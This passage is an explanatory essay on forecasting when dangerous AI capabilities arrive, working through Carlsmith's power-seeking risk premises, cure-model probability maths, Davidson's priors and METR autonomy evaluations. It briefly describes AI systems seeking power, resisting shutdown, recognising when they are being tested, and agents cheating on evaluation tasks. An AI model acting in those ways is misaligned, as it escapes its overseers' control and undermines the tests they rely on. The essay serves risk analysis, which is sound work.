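# Do autonomy evaluations change whether dangerous AI capabilities arrive, or only when?

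## What does a capability premise with a date attached claim?

Existential risk from artificial intelligence is the risk that advanced AI systems cause human extinction or some other drastic and permanent loss of humanity's prospects. One well-known argument for taking the risk seriously is that power, such as money, computing hardware and influence over people, helps with almost any goal, so a capable AI system whose goals differ from what its makers intended might try to gain and keep it. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) rejects this argument but treats the version in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) as a leading formulation. Carlsmith wrote that version while working at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation.

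Carlsmith broke the argument into six premises and gave each a credence, meaning a degree of belief expressed as a probability. Each credence assumes that the earlier premises are true, so multiplying all six gives the probability that every premise is true. An argument built this way is a premise chain. The first premise in this one is a dated capability premise, a claim that AI systems with stated abilities will be possible by a stated year, the deadline, which Carlsmith sets at 2070.

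| | By 2070, in plain words | Credence | Product so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | It becomes possible and financially feasible to build AI systems that are highly capable, make plans and understand power | 65% | 65% |
| 2 | There are strong incentives to build and deploy such systems | 80% | 52% |
| 3 | Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
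| 4 | Some deployed systems do seek power in unintended ways, causing more than $1 trillion of damage between them | 65% | 14% |
| 5 | This power-seeking grows until almost all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6 | That loss amounts to an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounded the result to about 5% and a year later raised it to above 10%. He asked readers to treat the numbers as tentative. When he used low and high guesses for each premise, the product ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and what he had been thinking about.

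The words "by 2070" apply to all six premises, including the catastrophe at the end. The first premise is true only if the relevant systems become possible by then, and the events in the other five must happen in the time that remains. If the systems first became possible in 2069, everything else would have to happen within about a year to count.

Premise 1 is also the only one purely about ability. The others concern incentives, the goals of AI systems, human efforts at correction, and what would be lost. Thorstad labels Premise 1 "Possibility" and notes that a critic could doubt, on technological grounds, that anyone will be able by 2070 to build systems powerful enough to disempower humanity. Thorstad's own objections are to the premises about power-seeking.

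### The three parts of an APS system

Carlsmith calls the systems in premise 1 APS systems, for advanced, planning and strategically aware. All three properties have to be present together.

Advanced capability means outperforming the best humans at some set of tasks that give significant power in today's world when done at a high level. Carlsmith's examples include scientific research, engineering, hacking, persuasion, and strategy in business, war or politics. An APS system doesn't have to beat people at everything, so the bar is lower than for "human-level AI", "superintelligence" or "AGI" (artificial general intelligence), which Carlsmith distinguishes from this condition. Many smaller systems working together can also qualify, but together they have to automate the tasks more or less fully. A system that makes a chemist twice as productive, while the chemist still decides which experiments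 to run, would fall short on chemistry.

Agentic planning means using models of the world to make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives. A typical human example is planning a trip from New York to San Francisco and then taking it. Carlsmith's test is whether treating a system as a planner predicts what it does, regardless of how it works inside. MuZero, a program that learns a model of a game such as chess and uses it to choose moves, passes this test, but a thermostat doesn't. Writing an excellent business plan on request doesn't by itself make a language model an agentic planner, because producing the text of a plan is different from choosing outputs to advance an objective.

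The definition of "agent" leaves out several things people often read into the word. The system doesn't need long-term goals, the same goals in every situation, or any goals at all before someone gives it a task. It also doesn't need to plan all the time or be able to modify itself. This makes premise 1 easier to satisfy, but it also makes the argument depend much more on the later premises, since a system that plans only within an assigned task is a less obvious candidate for seizing power than one with lasting goals of its own.

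Strategic awareness is the hardest of the three to define. It requires that the models a system uses in planning represent reasonably accurately what would follow from gaining or keeping power over humans and the real-world environment. Carlsmith's two sample questions ask what would happen if the system got more computing power and what would happen if it resisted a human attempt to shut it down. A strategically aware planner could answer these about as well as a person can, and would use the same knowledge when it plans. AlphaGo, the program that mastered the board game Go, lacks strategic awareness because it models only the game. A text-predicting model such as GPT-3 could lack it because it contains plenty of knowledge about power but doesn't use any of it to make plans.

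AI systems can therefore progress much further on one property than on another. AlphaGo could plan but had no strategic awareness, while a chatbot with broad knowledge might have more strategic awareness than planning ability.

Carlsmith set the threshold low because he wanted a condition that dangerous systems would have to meet, and he accepted that some systems meeting it might pose little threat. He also admitted that the boundaries are vague and that he had not worded the premises precisely enough for a prediction market. Two people could therefore agree on every fact about the AI systems of 2069 and still disagree about whether the premise had come true.

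### "Possible" means that someone could build it

Premise 1 is true if, by the deadline, people could build an APS system, even if nobody has built one. Carlsmith describes the underlying question as whether humans learn to create such systems by 2070, and he discusses the reasons for building them in premise 2.

Deliberate restraint can affect the first premise or only later ones, depending on how early it comes. If several companies have the knowledge, chips and money to build an APS system by 2060, but governments forbid the last step, premise 1 is true even though no such system exists. But premise 1 is false if a ban in 2030 shuts down the research needed to learn how to build one, and the ban holds.

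The words "financially feasible" exclude a system that engineers know how to train but nobody can afford. In *Forecasting transformative AI*, Holden Karnofsky estimated that training a model ten times the size of a human brain on tasks lasting days to months would have cost roughly a million trillion dollars in 2021, far more than all the wealth in the world.

Surveys of AI researchers use a similar idea of possibility. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), which surveyed 352 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences, defined the automation of an occupation by what machines "could be built" to do. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) told respondents to "Think feasibility, not adoption" and to assume that scientific work would continue without major disruption. Carlsmith's premise carries no such assumption, so his 65%, unlike the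 survey figures, has to account for the chance of a great war or a lasting ban on research. Other things equal, a survey answer should be somewhat higher than a credence in premise 1 for the same milestone.

Small changes in wording can alter the claim more than they seem to. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) adapts Carlsmith's argument and replaces the first premise with the claim that the relevant systems will be developed in the "not-too-distant future". That version drops the deadline and changes "could" to "will". In the world of 2060 where governments forbid the last step, Carlsmith's premise would be true, but this one might well be false.

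### Why 2070, and where the 65% came from

Carlsmith chose the year partly to keep vividly in mind that he and many of his readers, or their children, should expect to live to see the claims confirmed or refuted. He added that the main arguments do not depend on when the relevant systems arrive. If it is hard to give an AI system the right goals, it is hard whether the year is 2060 or 2160. The date does affect how much people can learn in advance, because present-day systems are a better guide to systems ten years away than to those a century away.

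Carlsmith's 65% is a personal judgement. He spent little of the report on it, referred readers to other investigations at Open Philanthropy, and encouraged anyone with a different forecast to use their own number. He did list some of what he considered.

The most elaborate item was a model that Ajeya Cotra, also at Open Philanthropy, published in draft in 2020. It forecasts when "transformative AI" will arrive, meaning AI with an impact at least as large as that of the Industrial Revolution. The research group Epoch AI later published an explanation of the model. Cotra treats computation as the main bottleneck and estimates how much of it would be needed to train transformative AI with 2020 methods, and when somebody will be able to afford that much.

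For the first half, Cotra uses the human brain as proof that general intelligence is possible and asks how much computation went into "training" it. There is no single right way to count, so she makes six estimates. One counts only the processing a brain does between birth and age 32, which leads to a median of about 10^28 arithmetic operations. Another counts the activity of all nervous systems since the first neurons evolved, about 10^41. Three more, which together get most of the weight, start from the brain's processing speed and estimate how much data a neural network running at that speed would need. The last starts from the amount of information in the human genome. Cotra gives the six estimates 90% of the weight and keeps 10% for the possibility that all of them are far too low.

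For the second half, she projects that algorithms will become more efficient, computation cheaper and budgets larger. She caps spending on a single training run at 1% of the GDP of the largest country, and expects the fall in hardware prices to level off eventually. Combining the two halves gives a probability for each year. Epoch AI reports about 8% before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100. Carlsmith took a figure of more than 65% by 2070 from the model.

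How well this supports premise 1 depends on whether computation is the bottleneck. Karnofsky, who found the model the most informative forecast available, points out that training also requires a way to give an AI system an enormous number of attempts at the tasks that matter, and that arranging this might be prohibitively difficult. He also lists ways in which the model could be too cautious, such as the discovery of a much more efficient training method, and he thought it more likely to be too cautious than not cautious enough. The model gives the probability that a certain amount of computation becomes affordable, and relies on the assumption that the ability would probably follow.

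The next item was a pair of forecasts from Metaculus, a public forecasting platform. In April 2021 its users gave a 54% chance of machines matching human intelligence by 2040, and their median date for the first publicly known AGI was 2038. At face value, these forecasts are more bullish than Carlsmith's, but they measure something slightly different. Metaculus's current AGI questions are about a system that has been "devised, tested, and publicly announced", whereas premise 1 can come true without any announcement.

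The expert surveys were the weakest support. Researchers in 2017 gave a median probability of more than 30% or more than 50%, depending on how the question was framed, that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2066. They gave 3% or 10% for the full automation of labour by the same year. These answers are hard to reconcile, since machines that could do every task better and more cheaply should also be able to do every job. Carlsmith called the experts' views inconsistent and advised against giving the specific numbers much weight. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, also finds that expert surveys in general produce substantially different results under different framings, and that the researchers who answer may be unusually optimistic about their field.

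None of these forecasts is about APS systems. Cotra's milestone is an effect on the world, the 2017 survey asked about all tasks or all jobs, and Metaculus asked about general intelligence. The survey milestone is broader than premise 1 requires, which is one reason to give premise 1 a higher probability than the experts gave that milestone. Carlsmith's estimate falls among these forecasts but doesn't follow from any of them.

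He was firmer about the bottom of the range, and named no matching limit at the top. He could imagine going somewhat below 65%, but said that a figure under 10%, for example, seemed "weirdly confident". He thought the difficulty of forecasting decades ahead did not justify assuming that the probability was very low.

### Two kinds of test

The items on Carlsmith's list were models, forecasts and opinions. Researchers can now add direct tests of two abilities close to those in the APS definition. An autonomy evaluation tests how well an AI agent completes multi-step tasks without human help. An agent is a model connected to tools, such as a command line or a web browser, that let it act as well as answer. Evaluators often express the result as a time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in human expert working time, that the agent completes with a stated reliability, usually 50%.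 An agent with a two-hour horizon succeeds about half the time at tasks that take an expert two hours, however long the agent spends on them. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, publishes the best-known figures. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 retrospective on Cotra's forecasting model, credits her report with introducing the term "time horizon", in connection with how far ahead an AI system would need to plan.

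The other kind of test measures situational awareness, which is a model's knowledge of what it is and of its circumstances, and its use of that knowledge. A tester might check whether a model knows that it is a language model, or whether it can tell a test from a conversation with a real user. The second ability is called evaluation awareness.

Autonomy evaluations mainly provide evidence about agentic planning, and about advanced capability when the tasks are hard enough. Situational-awareness tests correspond only loosely to strategic awareness. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* uses a situational-awareness condition under which some AI systems know that they are AI systems and whether they are in training or deployment. Carlsmith's strategic-awareness condition is broader, since a model could recognise a test every time and still have a poor grasp of what it would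 gain from more computing power.

### The other 35%

In an appendix, Carlsmith negates the first premise and assigns a 35% probability to its not being possible and financially feasible to build APS systems before 2070. That 35% includes futures in which the systems become possible later, such as in 2085 or 2140, as well as futures in which they never do.

An everyday forecast has the same ambiguity. Two people might both put 65% on a parcel arriving by Friday, one because they are sure the sender posted it but have doubts about the courier, and the other because they trust the courier completely but have doubts about whether the sender posted it. If they then hear that the courier has become much faster, the first person should raise their estimate and the second has no reason to.

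Carlsmith's wording suggests that much of his remaining 35% is for arrival after 2070 rather than never. He writes that, short of catastrophe, deliberate choice or some other disruption of science, humans will probably be able at some point to create agents that rival or exceed their own abilities. He also says that his estimates are for 2070 and would be higher for later dates. But he never divides the 35% between "later" and "never", and premise 1 would have the same 65% probability whatever the split. Cotra's model also combines late arrival with no arrival, in the roughly 22% it leaves after 2100.

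## How can evidence move "whether" and "when" separately?

Dividing Carlsmith's remaining 35% into "later" and "never" takes two numbers where he gave one. The first is the probability of ever arriving, π, which is the chance that the capability becomes possible at any date, however distant. (The letter has nothing to do with circles here.) The second is the conditional timing, G(t), which is the chance that the capability arrives by year t, assuming that it arrives at all. Multiplying them gives the probability of a premise with deadline Y:

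F(Y) = π × G(Y)

This is the ordinary rule for combining probabilities, and it requires no assumptions about AI. The premise comes true only if the capability arrives at some time and that time is before the deadline. The other 35% is the sum of π × (1 − G(Y)), the chance that the capability arrives after the deadline, and 1 − π, the chance that it never arrives.

Different combinations of π and G can produce the same 65% forecast of arrival by 2070. A forecaster could have a π of 65% and be certain that any arrival will come before 2070, or have a π of 100% and see a 35% chance that it comes later, or hold some position in between. New evidence can change π, G or both, and its effect on F depends on the values the forecaster started with.

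### A formula from cancer research

Medical statisticians have used this formula for decades, because some patients relapse after treatment and others never do. Maller, Resnick and colleagues (2024), in *Mixture cure model methodology in survival analysis*, trace the idea to J. W. Boag's *Maximum Likelihood Estimates of the Proportion of Patients Cured by Cancer Therapy* (1949). Boag had noticed that the survival times of patients who died of their cancer roughly followed a lognormal distribution, in which most deaths come fairly early and a few come very late. But he expected many other patients to be alive and free of symptoms after ten years if their treatment had started early in the disease. He proposed that treatment permanently cures some proportion of patients and that the rest have lognormal survival times, and he fitted this model to the records of 121 women with breast cancer.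 Maller and colleagues estimate from the same data that about 30% were cured (95% confidence interval 19% to 48%).

Statisticians now call this the mixture cure model. Silva-Resende, Alvares and colleagues (2026), in *A parametric framework for assessing and estimating sufficient follow-up time*, credit it to Boag and to Berkson and Gage's *Survival Curve for Cancer Patients Following Treatment* (1952). In the model, people who have not had the event by time t either are cured and never will, or are uncured and will have it later. The share of the population that has had the event by time t is π × G(t), where π is the uncured share and G(t) is the fraction of uncured people who have had the event by then. Criminologists' data on the time from prison release to re-arrest have the same structure, since some released prisoners are never re-arrested.

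Estimating the share of patients who are cured requires long follow-up. *A Tutorial for Evaluating Cure Model Appropriateness* (Mudunkotuwa, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a leukaemia trial that followed patients for about seven years. Relapses and other failures become rarer after year four, and none occur for more than a year before follow-up ends. The survival curve flattens, which suggests that most of the remaining patients are cured. With the same data cut off after one year, the curve is still falling. A patient who is well at that point may be cured or may relapse two months later, and there is no way to tell which from one year of data.

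Formally, observation must continue past the latest time at which an uncured patient could still have the event. *A two-sample comparison of mean survival times of uncured sub-populations* (2023) explains that if observation stops earlier, patients who have the event after the cut-off look the same in the data as patients who never have it. Silva-Resende and colleagues add that short follow-up often makes the cured share look too large, because patients who would have relapsed later are still well when the study ends. Statisticians can extrapolate beyond the data by assuming a particular shape for the curve, such as the lognormal. But Maller and colleagues point out that when follow-up is too short, such a model still makes it hard to distinguish a population in which everyone eventually has the event from one in which some never do.

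The wait needed to estimate a cure rate depends on how slow the disease is, and hardly at all on how many patients recover. In *Minimum follow-up time required for the estimation of statistical cure*, Tai, Yu and colleagues (2005) fitted lognormal curves to data from a US cancer registry. For each type of cancer, they calculated how long it would take until fewer than 2.25% of the eventual deaths from it remained. The result was 2.6 years for pancreatic cancer, 36.2 years for breast cancer and 134.1 years for thyroid cancer, which is longer than anyone lives. They concluded that it may never be possible to estimate the cure rate for some slow cancers.

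AI forecasters have only one history to study, whereas the cancer researchers had many patients. For AI, π is therefore a degree of belief, not a proportion measured from a curve that flattens out, and evidence about it must come largely from sources other than the waiting time. Doctors need such evidence too. Mudunkotuwa and colleagues' procedure begins, before anyone looks at a curve, by asking clinicians whether a permanent cure is plausible for the disease and whether late relapses are likely.

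### Two forecasters who both say 65%

Suppose that two forecasters, A and B, both give a 65% chance of arrival by 2070 (all their numbers are invented for illustration). A is less sure than B that the capability will ever arrive (π = 70%), but expects it soon if it does. B is almost sure that it will arrive (π = 95%), but expects a longer wait. Both count years from 2021, when Carlsmith published his estimate, so the deadline is 49 years away. Both model the waiting time with a lognormal distribution whose spread (σ) is 1, so moving up one standard deviation multiplies the wait by about 2.7.

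These choices fix the median arrival dates. For A, G(2070) must be 65/70, or about 93%, which puts 2070 about 1.47 standard deviations above the middle of a bell curve. A's median wait is therefore 49 years divided by 2.7 to the power 1.47, or about 11 years, which gives 2032. For B, G(2070) must be 65/95, or about 68%, which puts 2070 about 0.48 standard deviations above the middle. The same calculation gives B a median wait of about 30 years, to 2051.

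Now suppose both forecasters learn that progress is twice as fast as they thought, and halve every waiting time. This moves the deadline 0.69 standard deviations higher in each forecaster's distribution. A's G(2070) goes from 93% to 98.5%, and B's from 68% to 88%. After multiplying by π, A now gives 69% for arrival by 2070, and B gives 84%.

Next, both see evidence that bears only on whether the capability will ever arrive. They agree that this evidence is five times as probable if the capability will arrive as if it won't, so the likelihood ratio is 5. Each therefore multiplies their odds of arrival by 5. A's odds go from 70:30 to 350:30, so π becomes 92%. B's odds go from 95:5 to 475:5, so π becomes 99%. The probability of arrival by 2070 is now 91% for A and 87% for B.

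| Illustrative figures | Forecaster A | Forecaster B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of ever arriving, π | 70% | 95% |
| Median arrival date, if it arrives | 2032 | 2051 |
| Arrives by 2070 | 65% | 65% |
| Arrives after 2070 | 5% | 30% |
| Never arrives | 30% | 5% |
| By 2070, after halving all waiting times | 69% | 84% |
| By 2070, after also applying a likelihood ratio of 5 | 91% | 87% |

The two forecasters saw the same evidence and ended up close together, but nearly all of B's increase came from the evidence about speed, while nearly all of A's came from the evidence about whether dangerous capabilities arrive at all. Applying the likelihood ratio first would have raised A's estimate from 65% to 86% and B's only to 68%, but the final estimates would have been the same.

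Each kind of evidence can raise F(Y) only so far. Because G can't exceed 100%, evidence about timing can't by itself raise F(Y) above π. A would stay at or below 70% even after shortening the expected wait from years to weeks. Evidence about whether the capability will arrive can't raise F(Y) above G(Y), so without the news about speed, B would be at 68% even with proof of eventual arrival.

Carlsmith seems closer to B than to A, because his wording leans towards "later" over "never". If so, news about speed should change his 65% a lot, and he gives "never" a smaller probability for other evidence to reduce.

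### The effect depends on the deadline

A small shift in timing changes F(Y) by roughly π × g(Y) × the size of the shift, where g(Y) is the probability density at the deadline, or the share of the conditional timing distribution that falls in each year around that date. If many of the arrivals a forecaster imagines fall just after the deadline, bringing every arrival forward by a few years moves many of them before it, but if few do, F(Y) hardly changes.

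The table shows B's probabilities for five possible deadlines. In the third column, every arrival date is five years earlier, and in the last column, every waiting time is half as long.

| Deadline | B's starting probability | All dates five years earlier | All waiting times halved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2040 | 30.4% | 38.7% | 56.0% |
| 2050 | 45.8% | 51.8% | 70.4% |
| 2070 | 65.0% | 68.2% | 83.6% |
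| 2100 | 78.9% | 80.4% | 90.3% |
| 2200 | 91.4% | 91.6% | 94.4% |

A five-year shift changes the probability of arrival before a 2040 deadline by more than eight percentage points, and before a 2200 deadline by 0.2 points. Halving the waiting times adds the most at the 2040 and 2050 deadlines, about 25 points each, and both deadlines fall before B's median of 2051. At later deadlines, all the probabilities approach 95%, the limit set by B's π.

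A lognormal distribution has a long tail of late dates, so its density per year peaks before the median, in about 2032 for B. The five-year shift therefore matters more for a 2040 deadline than for a 2050 one, even though 2050 is closer to the median.

For A, the 2070 deadline is 38 years after the median, so moving all of A's dates five years earlier would add less than one point to A's probability for 2070. Two people can therefore accept everything in the same report of faster progress and still reasonably disagree about whether it matters for a premise dated 2070.

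### What a year without arrival does

There is also a force in the opposite direction. Every year that passes without the capability is some evidence that it will never arrive.

Falk, Lipson and Konold (1994) illustrate this in *The Ups and Downs of the Hope Function In a Fruitless Search* with a tourist who is waiting at a bus stop at 11:30 p.m. The tourist knows that 60% of the city's routes still run at this hour, and that on those routes a bus comes once every half-hour. If the bus is running, it is equally likely to come in any of the six five-minute intervals before midnight. By their formula, the chance that a bus will come at all falls from 60% to 56% after five minutes without one, 43% after fifteen and 20% after twenty-five. Over the same twenty-five minutes, the chance that it will come in the next five minutes rises from 10% to 20%, because fewer intervals remain.

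The same calculation works for A. Of 1,000 futures that A considers possible, the capability arrives eventually in 700 and never in 300. In 342 of the 700, it arrives by 2032. If 2032 passes without it, A can rule those 342 out, which leaves 358 futures with a later arrival and 300 with none. The new π is 358 out of 658, or 54%. In general, after a wait over which the conditional timing has reached G, the new probability is:

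new π = π(1 − G) / (1 − πG)

Maller and colleagues give the same formula for the probability that a patient who has survived to time t is cured.

| If there is no arrival by | A's π | A's chance of arrival by 2070 | B's π | B's chance of arrival by 2070 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 (start) | 70% | 65% | 95% | 65% |
| 2032 | 54% | 47% | 94% | 59% |
| 2050 | 29% | 17% | 91% | 35% |
| 2070 | 14% | 0% | 86% | 0% |

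If the capability doesn't arrive, A's confidence that it ever will falls far more than B's, because A expected it early. B expected a wait, so B treats a decade without it as only weak evidence that it will never arrive. By Tai and colleagues' rule for cancer patients, B would have to watch until about 2245 before nearly all of the possible arrival dates had passed. After those 224 years without the capability, B would still give it a 30% chance of arriving.

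When the expected wait is shorter, each year without the capability lowers π more. If A halves all the waiting times and 2032 passes without the capability, A's π falls to 37%, compared with 54% under the original timing. A forecaster who responds to good test results by moving the dates earlier but leaving π unchanged should therefore expect π to fall quickly if the capability doesn't arrive.

Someone who starts with π = 100% can't learn that the answer is "never". In Falk and colleagues' example, Sherlock Holmes is certain that one of six plaster busts contains a pearl, so he can smash five empty ones without losing any confidence.

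All of this assumes that people can tell whether the capability has arrived, as they can with a bus. The definition of an APS system is so vague that it may not be clear whether a given year counts as another year of waiting.

### Davidson's forecast from failure alone

Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, also from Open Philanthropy, worked out how far this kind of reasoning can go. Davidson imagines someone isolated since 1956, when the field of AI began, who hears once a year how much research effort and computing power has gone into AI, and that nobody has built AGI. Davidson then asks what this person should believe by 2021. AGI here means software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a human, at no greater cost, a higher bar than Carlsmith's.

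Davidson starts from a rule that the mathematician Laplace proposed for estimating whether the sun will rise tomorrow. The rule treats each year as a trial with the same unknown chance of success, and initially assumes that every chance from 0% to 100% is equally likely. After n failures and no successes, the chance of success on the next trial is 1/(n + 2). With 64 failed years by 2020, that chance is 1/66, and over the following 16 years the rule gives a 20% chance of AGI by 2036.

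Davidson rejects that answer because the rule's starting probability is too high. It implies that researchers in 1956 had a 50% chance of building AGI in their first year and a 91% chance within ten years. Ambitious research projects almost never succeed that quickly, and a forecast that starts so high is still too high after 64 years without success.

Davidson fixes this by estimating the first-year chance of AGI from evidence that includes 11 ambitious scientific and technological efforts, which took a median of 75 years, and how rarely a technology transforms work and society. Davidson calls the evidence weak, but it suggests a first-year chance between 1/1,000 and 1/100, with 1/300 as the central figure. If the first-year chance is 1/N, then in the standard version the chance after n failures is 1/(N + n). Sixty-four years of failure therefore lower the yearly chance only from 1/300 to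 1/364, compared with a drop from 1/2 to 1/66 under Laplace's rule. With the central figure, the chance of AGI by 2036 comes out at 4.2%.

So far the model has π = 100%, so AGI could take thousands of years but is certain to arrive if research continues forever. Davidson then adds the possibility that AGI is impossible, gives it a 20% weight in 1956, and updates that weight on the failures up to 2020. In the table, the second column follows from Davidson's formula for the yearly chance, and the other columns are his results.

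| First-year chance | Chance of AGI by 2020, if AGI is possible | Weight on "impossible" in 2020 | AGI by 2036, with no weight on "impossible" | AGI by 2036, with 20% initial weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/1,000 | 6% | 21% | 1.5% | 1.2% |
| 1/300 | 18% | 23% | 4.2% | 3.2% |
| 1/100 | 39% | 29% | 8.9% | 6.3% |
| 1/50 | 57% | 37% | 12% | 7.9% |
| 1/20 | 77% | 52% | 16% | 7.7% |
| 1/10 | 88% | 67% | 18% | 5.9% |

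The cure-model formula gives the same weights on "impossible" because it is the same calculation. The same pattern also separated A from B. Somebody who thought AGI would be easy has to explain why it isn't here, and "impossible" becomes a leading explanation. The most optimistic starting point in the table ends with a lower chance for 2036 than three of the more cautious ones.

Davidson considers a jump from 20% to 67% implausibly large and takes this as a strong reason to prefer first-year chances below 1/20. A critic could object that this is choosing assumptions to suit the conclusion. Davidson openly adjusts inputs and outputs until they fit together, and some of this seems hard to avoid with so little data.

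The size of the update also depends on what counts as a failed trial. If serious attempts at AGI only became possible in about 2000, when researchers could first afford roughly as much computing power as a brain uses, there were 20 failures by 2020 instead of 64. With a first-year chance of 1/100, the weight on "impossible" would rise from 20% to about 23%, compared with 29% in the table. Counting growth in the number of researchers or in computing power, instead of years, makes the update larger, because those inputs grew so fast that the lack of AGI by 2020 is more surprising.

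Davidson's overall estimate averages these ways of counting and gives an initial weight of 10% to AGI being impossible. The result is about an 8% chance of AGI by 2036, with a range from 1% to 18%, and about 20% by 2100. One of his main conclusions is that past failure to build AGI is a poor argument for very low probabilities. Anyone who gives AGI by 2036 a probability near 1% must have believed from the start that it would probably take hundreds or thousands of years.

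He also tried assuming no AGI by 2025 either, which lowers the estimate for 2036 from 8.0% to 4.6%. The estimate falls both because five of the sixteen years are gone and because the remaining ones look less promising. In the simplest version, with a first-year chance of 1/300, it falls from 4.2% to 2.9%, and almost all of that drop comes from the lost years. A forecast with a fixed deadline goes down as the deadline approaches, even if nobody becomes more pessimistic about the technology.

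Davidson's yearly chance of AGI falls with each failure, whereas the tourist's chance of seeing a bus in the next five minutes rises, because the tourist knows that if a bus is running, it will come before midnight. AGI has no known deadline, so each failure mainly suggests that the problem is harder than it seemed. If AGI requires several separate achievements, the yearly chance starts very low, rises for some decades and then falls. Davidson tested versions with 2 and with 100 such achievements, keeping the chance of success in the first century fixed, and the 4.2% estimate for 2036 rose to 5.4% and 6.9% respectively.

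The method deliberately ignores what AI systems can do, so the person in isolation never hears about chess programs, chatbots or the results of autonomy evaluations. Davidson offers the resulting estimate as a starting point to be updated on such evidence, and acknowledges that some readers consider this evidence the most important kind.

### When "never" only means "after the model stops"

In some models, the probability labelled "never" differs from 1 − π. Maresca (2025), in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, studies how households would save if they expected AI to replace human labour and the wealthy to control most of that AI. The model uses a probability of arrival for each year, taken from curves fitted to forecasts by Ajeya Cotra and by Metaculus users. These probabilities may add up to less than 100%, which allows for transformative AI never arriving.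 To keep the computation manageable, Maresca cuts the curve off after 60 years and adds the probability of any later arrival to "never invented".

That is reasonable for Maresca, who is studying today's interest rates. Maresca finds that these would rise to between 10% and 16% under the paper's main assumptions, and an arrival 80 years from now should have little effect on them. Cancer researchers make a similar compromise when they call patients "cured" once their risk of dying from the cancer is negligible rather than zero.

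Using the leftover probability as an estimate of "never" would be a mistake, though. If A and B cut their forecasts off after 60 years in the same way, A's "never" would go from 30% to 33% and B's from 5% to 29%. They would appear to nearly agree, even though A seriously doubts that the capability is achievable and B has almost no doubt that it is.

### Using evidence of progress

Once a year, households in Maresca's model rule out the year that has just passed and spread its probability over the remaining possibilities. Maresca calls this passive learning. The paper suggests active learning as a possible extension, in which households would also consider how many technical breakthroughs they had seen. Test scores would be the kind of evidence used in active learning.

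To use a test score, a forecaster has to estimate how probable it was under each possible arrival date, and how probable it was if the capability never arrives. Suppose a forecaster gives 35% to arrival before the deadline, 35% to arrival after it and 30% to "never", so that π is 70%. The test then produces a surprisingly high score, which the forecaster thinks had a 60% chance if arrival is early, 20% if it is late, and 40% if the capability never arrives, perhaps because progress could be fast right up to the point where it stops. Early and late arrival were equally likely, so the score had a 40% chance if the capability ever arrives, the same as if it never does. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1, and π stays at 70%. But the probability of arrival before the deadline rises from 35% to 52.5%, and the probability of later arrival falls from 35% to 17.5%.

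If the score instead had only a 10% chance of occurring when the capability never arrives, the likelihood ratio would be 4, π would rise to 90%, and the probability of arrival before the deadline would rise to 68%.

The likelihood ratio also depends on expected timing. If A and B both accepted the first set of chances, the score would favour eventual arrival by a ratio of about 1.4 for A and 1.2 for B. A's ratio is higher because A thinks arrival, if it happens, is more likely to be early, and early arrival would make the score likely.

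A score therefore changes only the timing in the special case where it was just as likely if the capability never arrives as if it does. Forecasters who agree about how fast progress is can still disagree about whether a score meets this condition, because they also need to judge how likely today's scores would be if there were a capability ceiling, a level at which progress would stop for technical reasons before reaching what the premise requires.

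## What do autonomy evaluations show about the pace of progress?

A forecaster needs to know what today's scores measure, and how accurately, before judging how likely those scores would be if there were a capability ceiling. METR's time horizons are a good starting point because they put models released since 2019 on a single scale.

### From a set of tasks to a time horizon

Time Horizon 1.1, the suite METR introduced in January 2026, has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person about a second and the longest more than 20 hours. Each comes with written instructions and a program that marks the result as a success or failure.

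METR first measures how long each task takes a person. According to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR pays professionals with an average of about five years of relevant experience to do the tasks as quickly as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the AI agents. The human time for a task is the geometric mean of the successful attempts, so successful attempts of one hour and four hours give two hours, compared with an ordinary average of two and a half. If METR has no reliable timings for a task, it uses an expert's estimate or the time someone took while checking the task for faults. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, report that there are typically about four attempts and that METR relied on an expert's estimate for 29% of the tasks.

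Next, METR connects the model to tools, adjusts the setup on a small practice set, and gives the agent six to eight independent attempts at each task. Each attempt passes or fails. Staff review suspicious runs for cheating and change the scores where necessary.

METR then fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success, p, to the human time for the task, t:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

The fitting procedure finds the values of h and β that best match each model's results. When t equals h, t/h is 1 and p is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The value of β sets how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The graph of p against the logarithm of t is an S-shaped logistic curve.

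The same curve gives a time horizon for any other level of reliability. At 80%, the horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β). If an agent has a 50% horizon of 12 hours and β is 1, its 80% horizon is 3 hours. If β is 0.5, its 80% horizon is 45 minutes. Two agents with the same 50% horizon can therefore differ a lot in how reliable they are on short tasks.

An agent with a two-hour horizon succeeds about half the time on two-hour tasks overall, but its chance of success varies widely from task to task. METR gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian find the same pattern across the data. If repeated attempts were independent and followed the fitted curve, about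 60% of the sets of attempts would be all passes or all failures, but the actual share is 83%.

Agents might do worse on long tasks because every extra hour brings another chance of a fatal mistake, or because long tasks are more likely to contain something the agent can't do at all. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026), which re-analyses METR's run-by-run data, reports that time-horizon curves can't separate these explanations, but repeated runs of the same task can. On a large share of tasks, agents either succeed on every run or fail on every run, which suggests that a good part of the failures come from things the agent can't do.

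### The results from March 2025 to November 2026

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (March 2025), METR's first published results, reported that the time a task takes humans strongly predicted whether a model would succeed at it. The 50% horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025.

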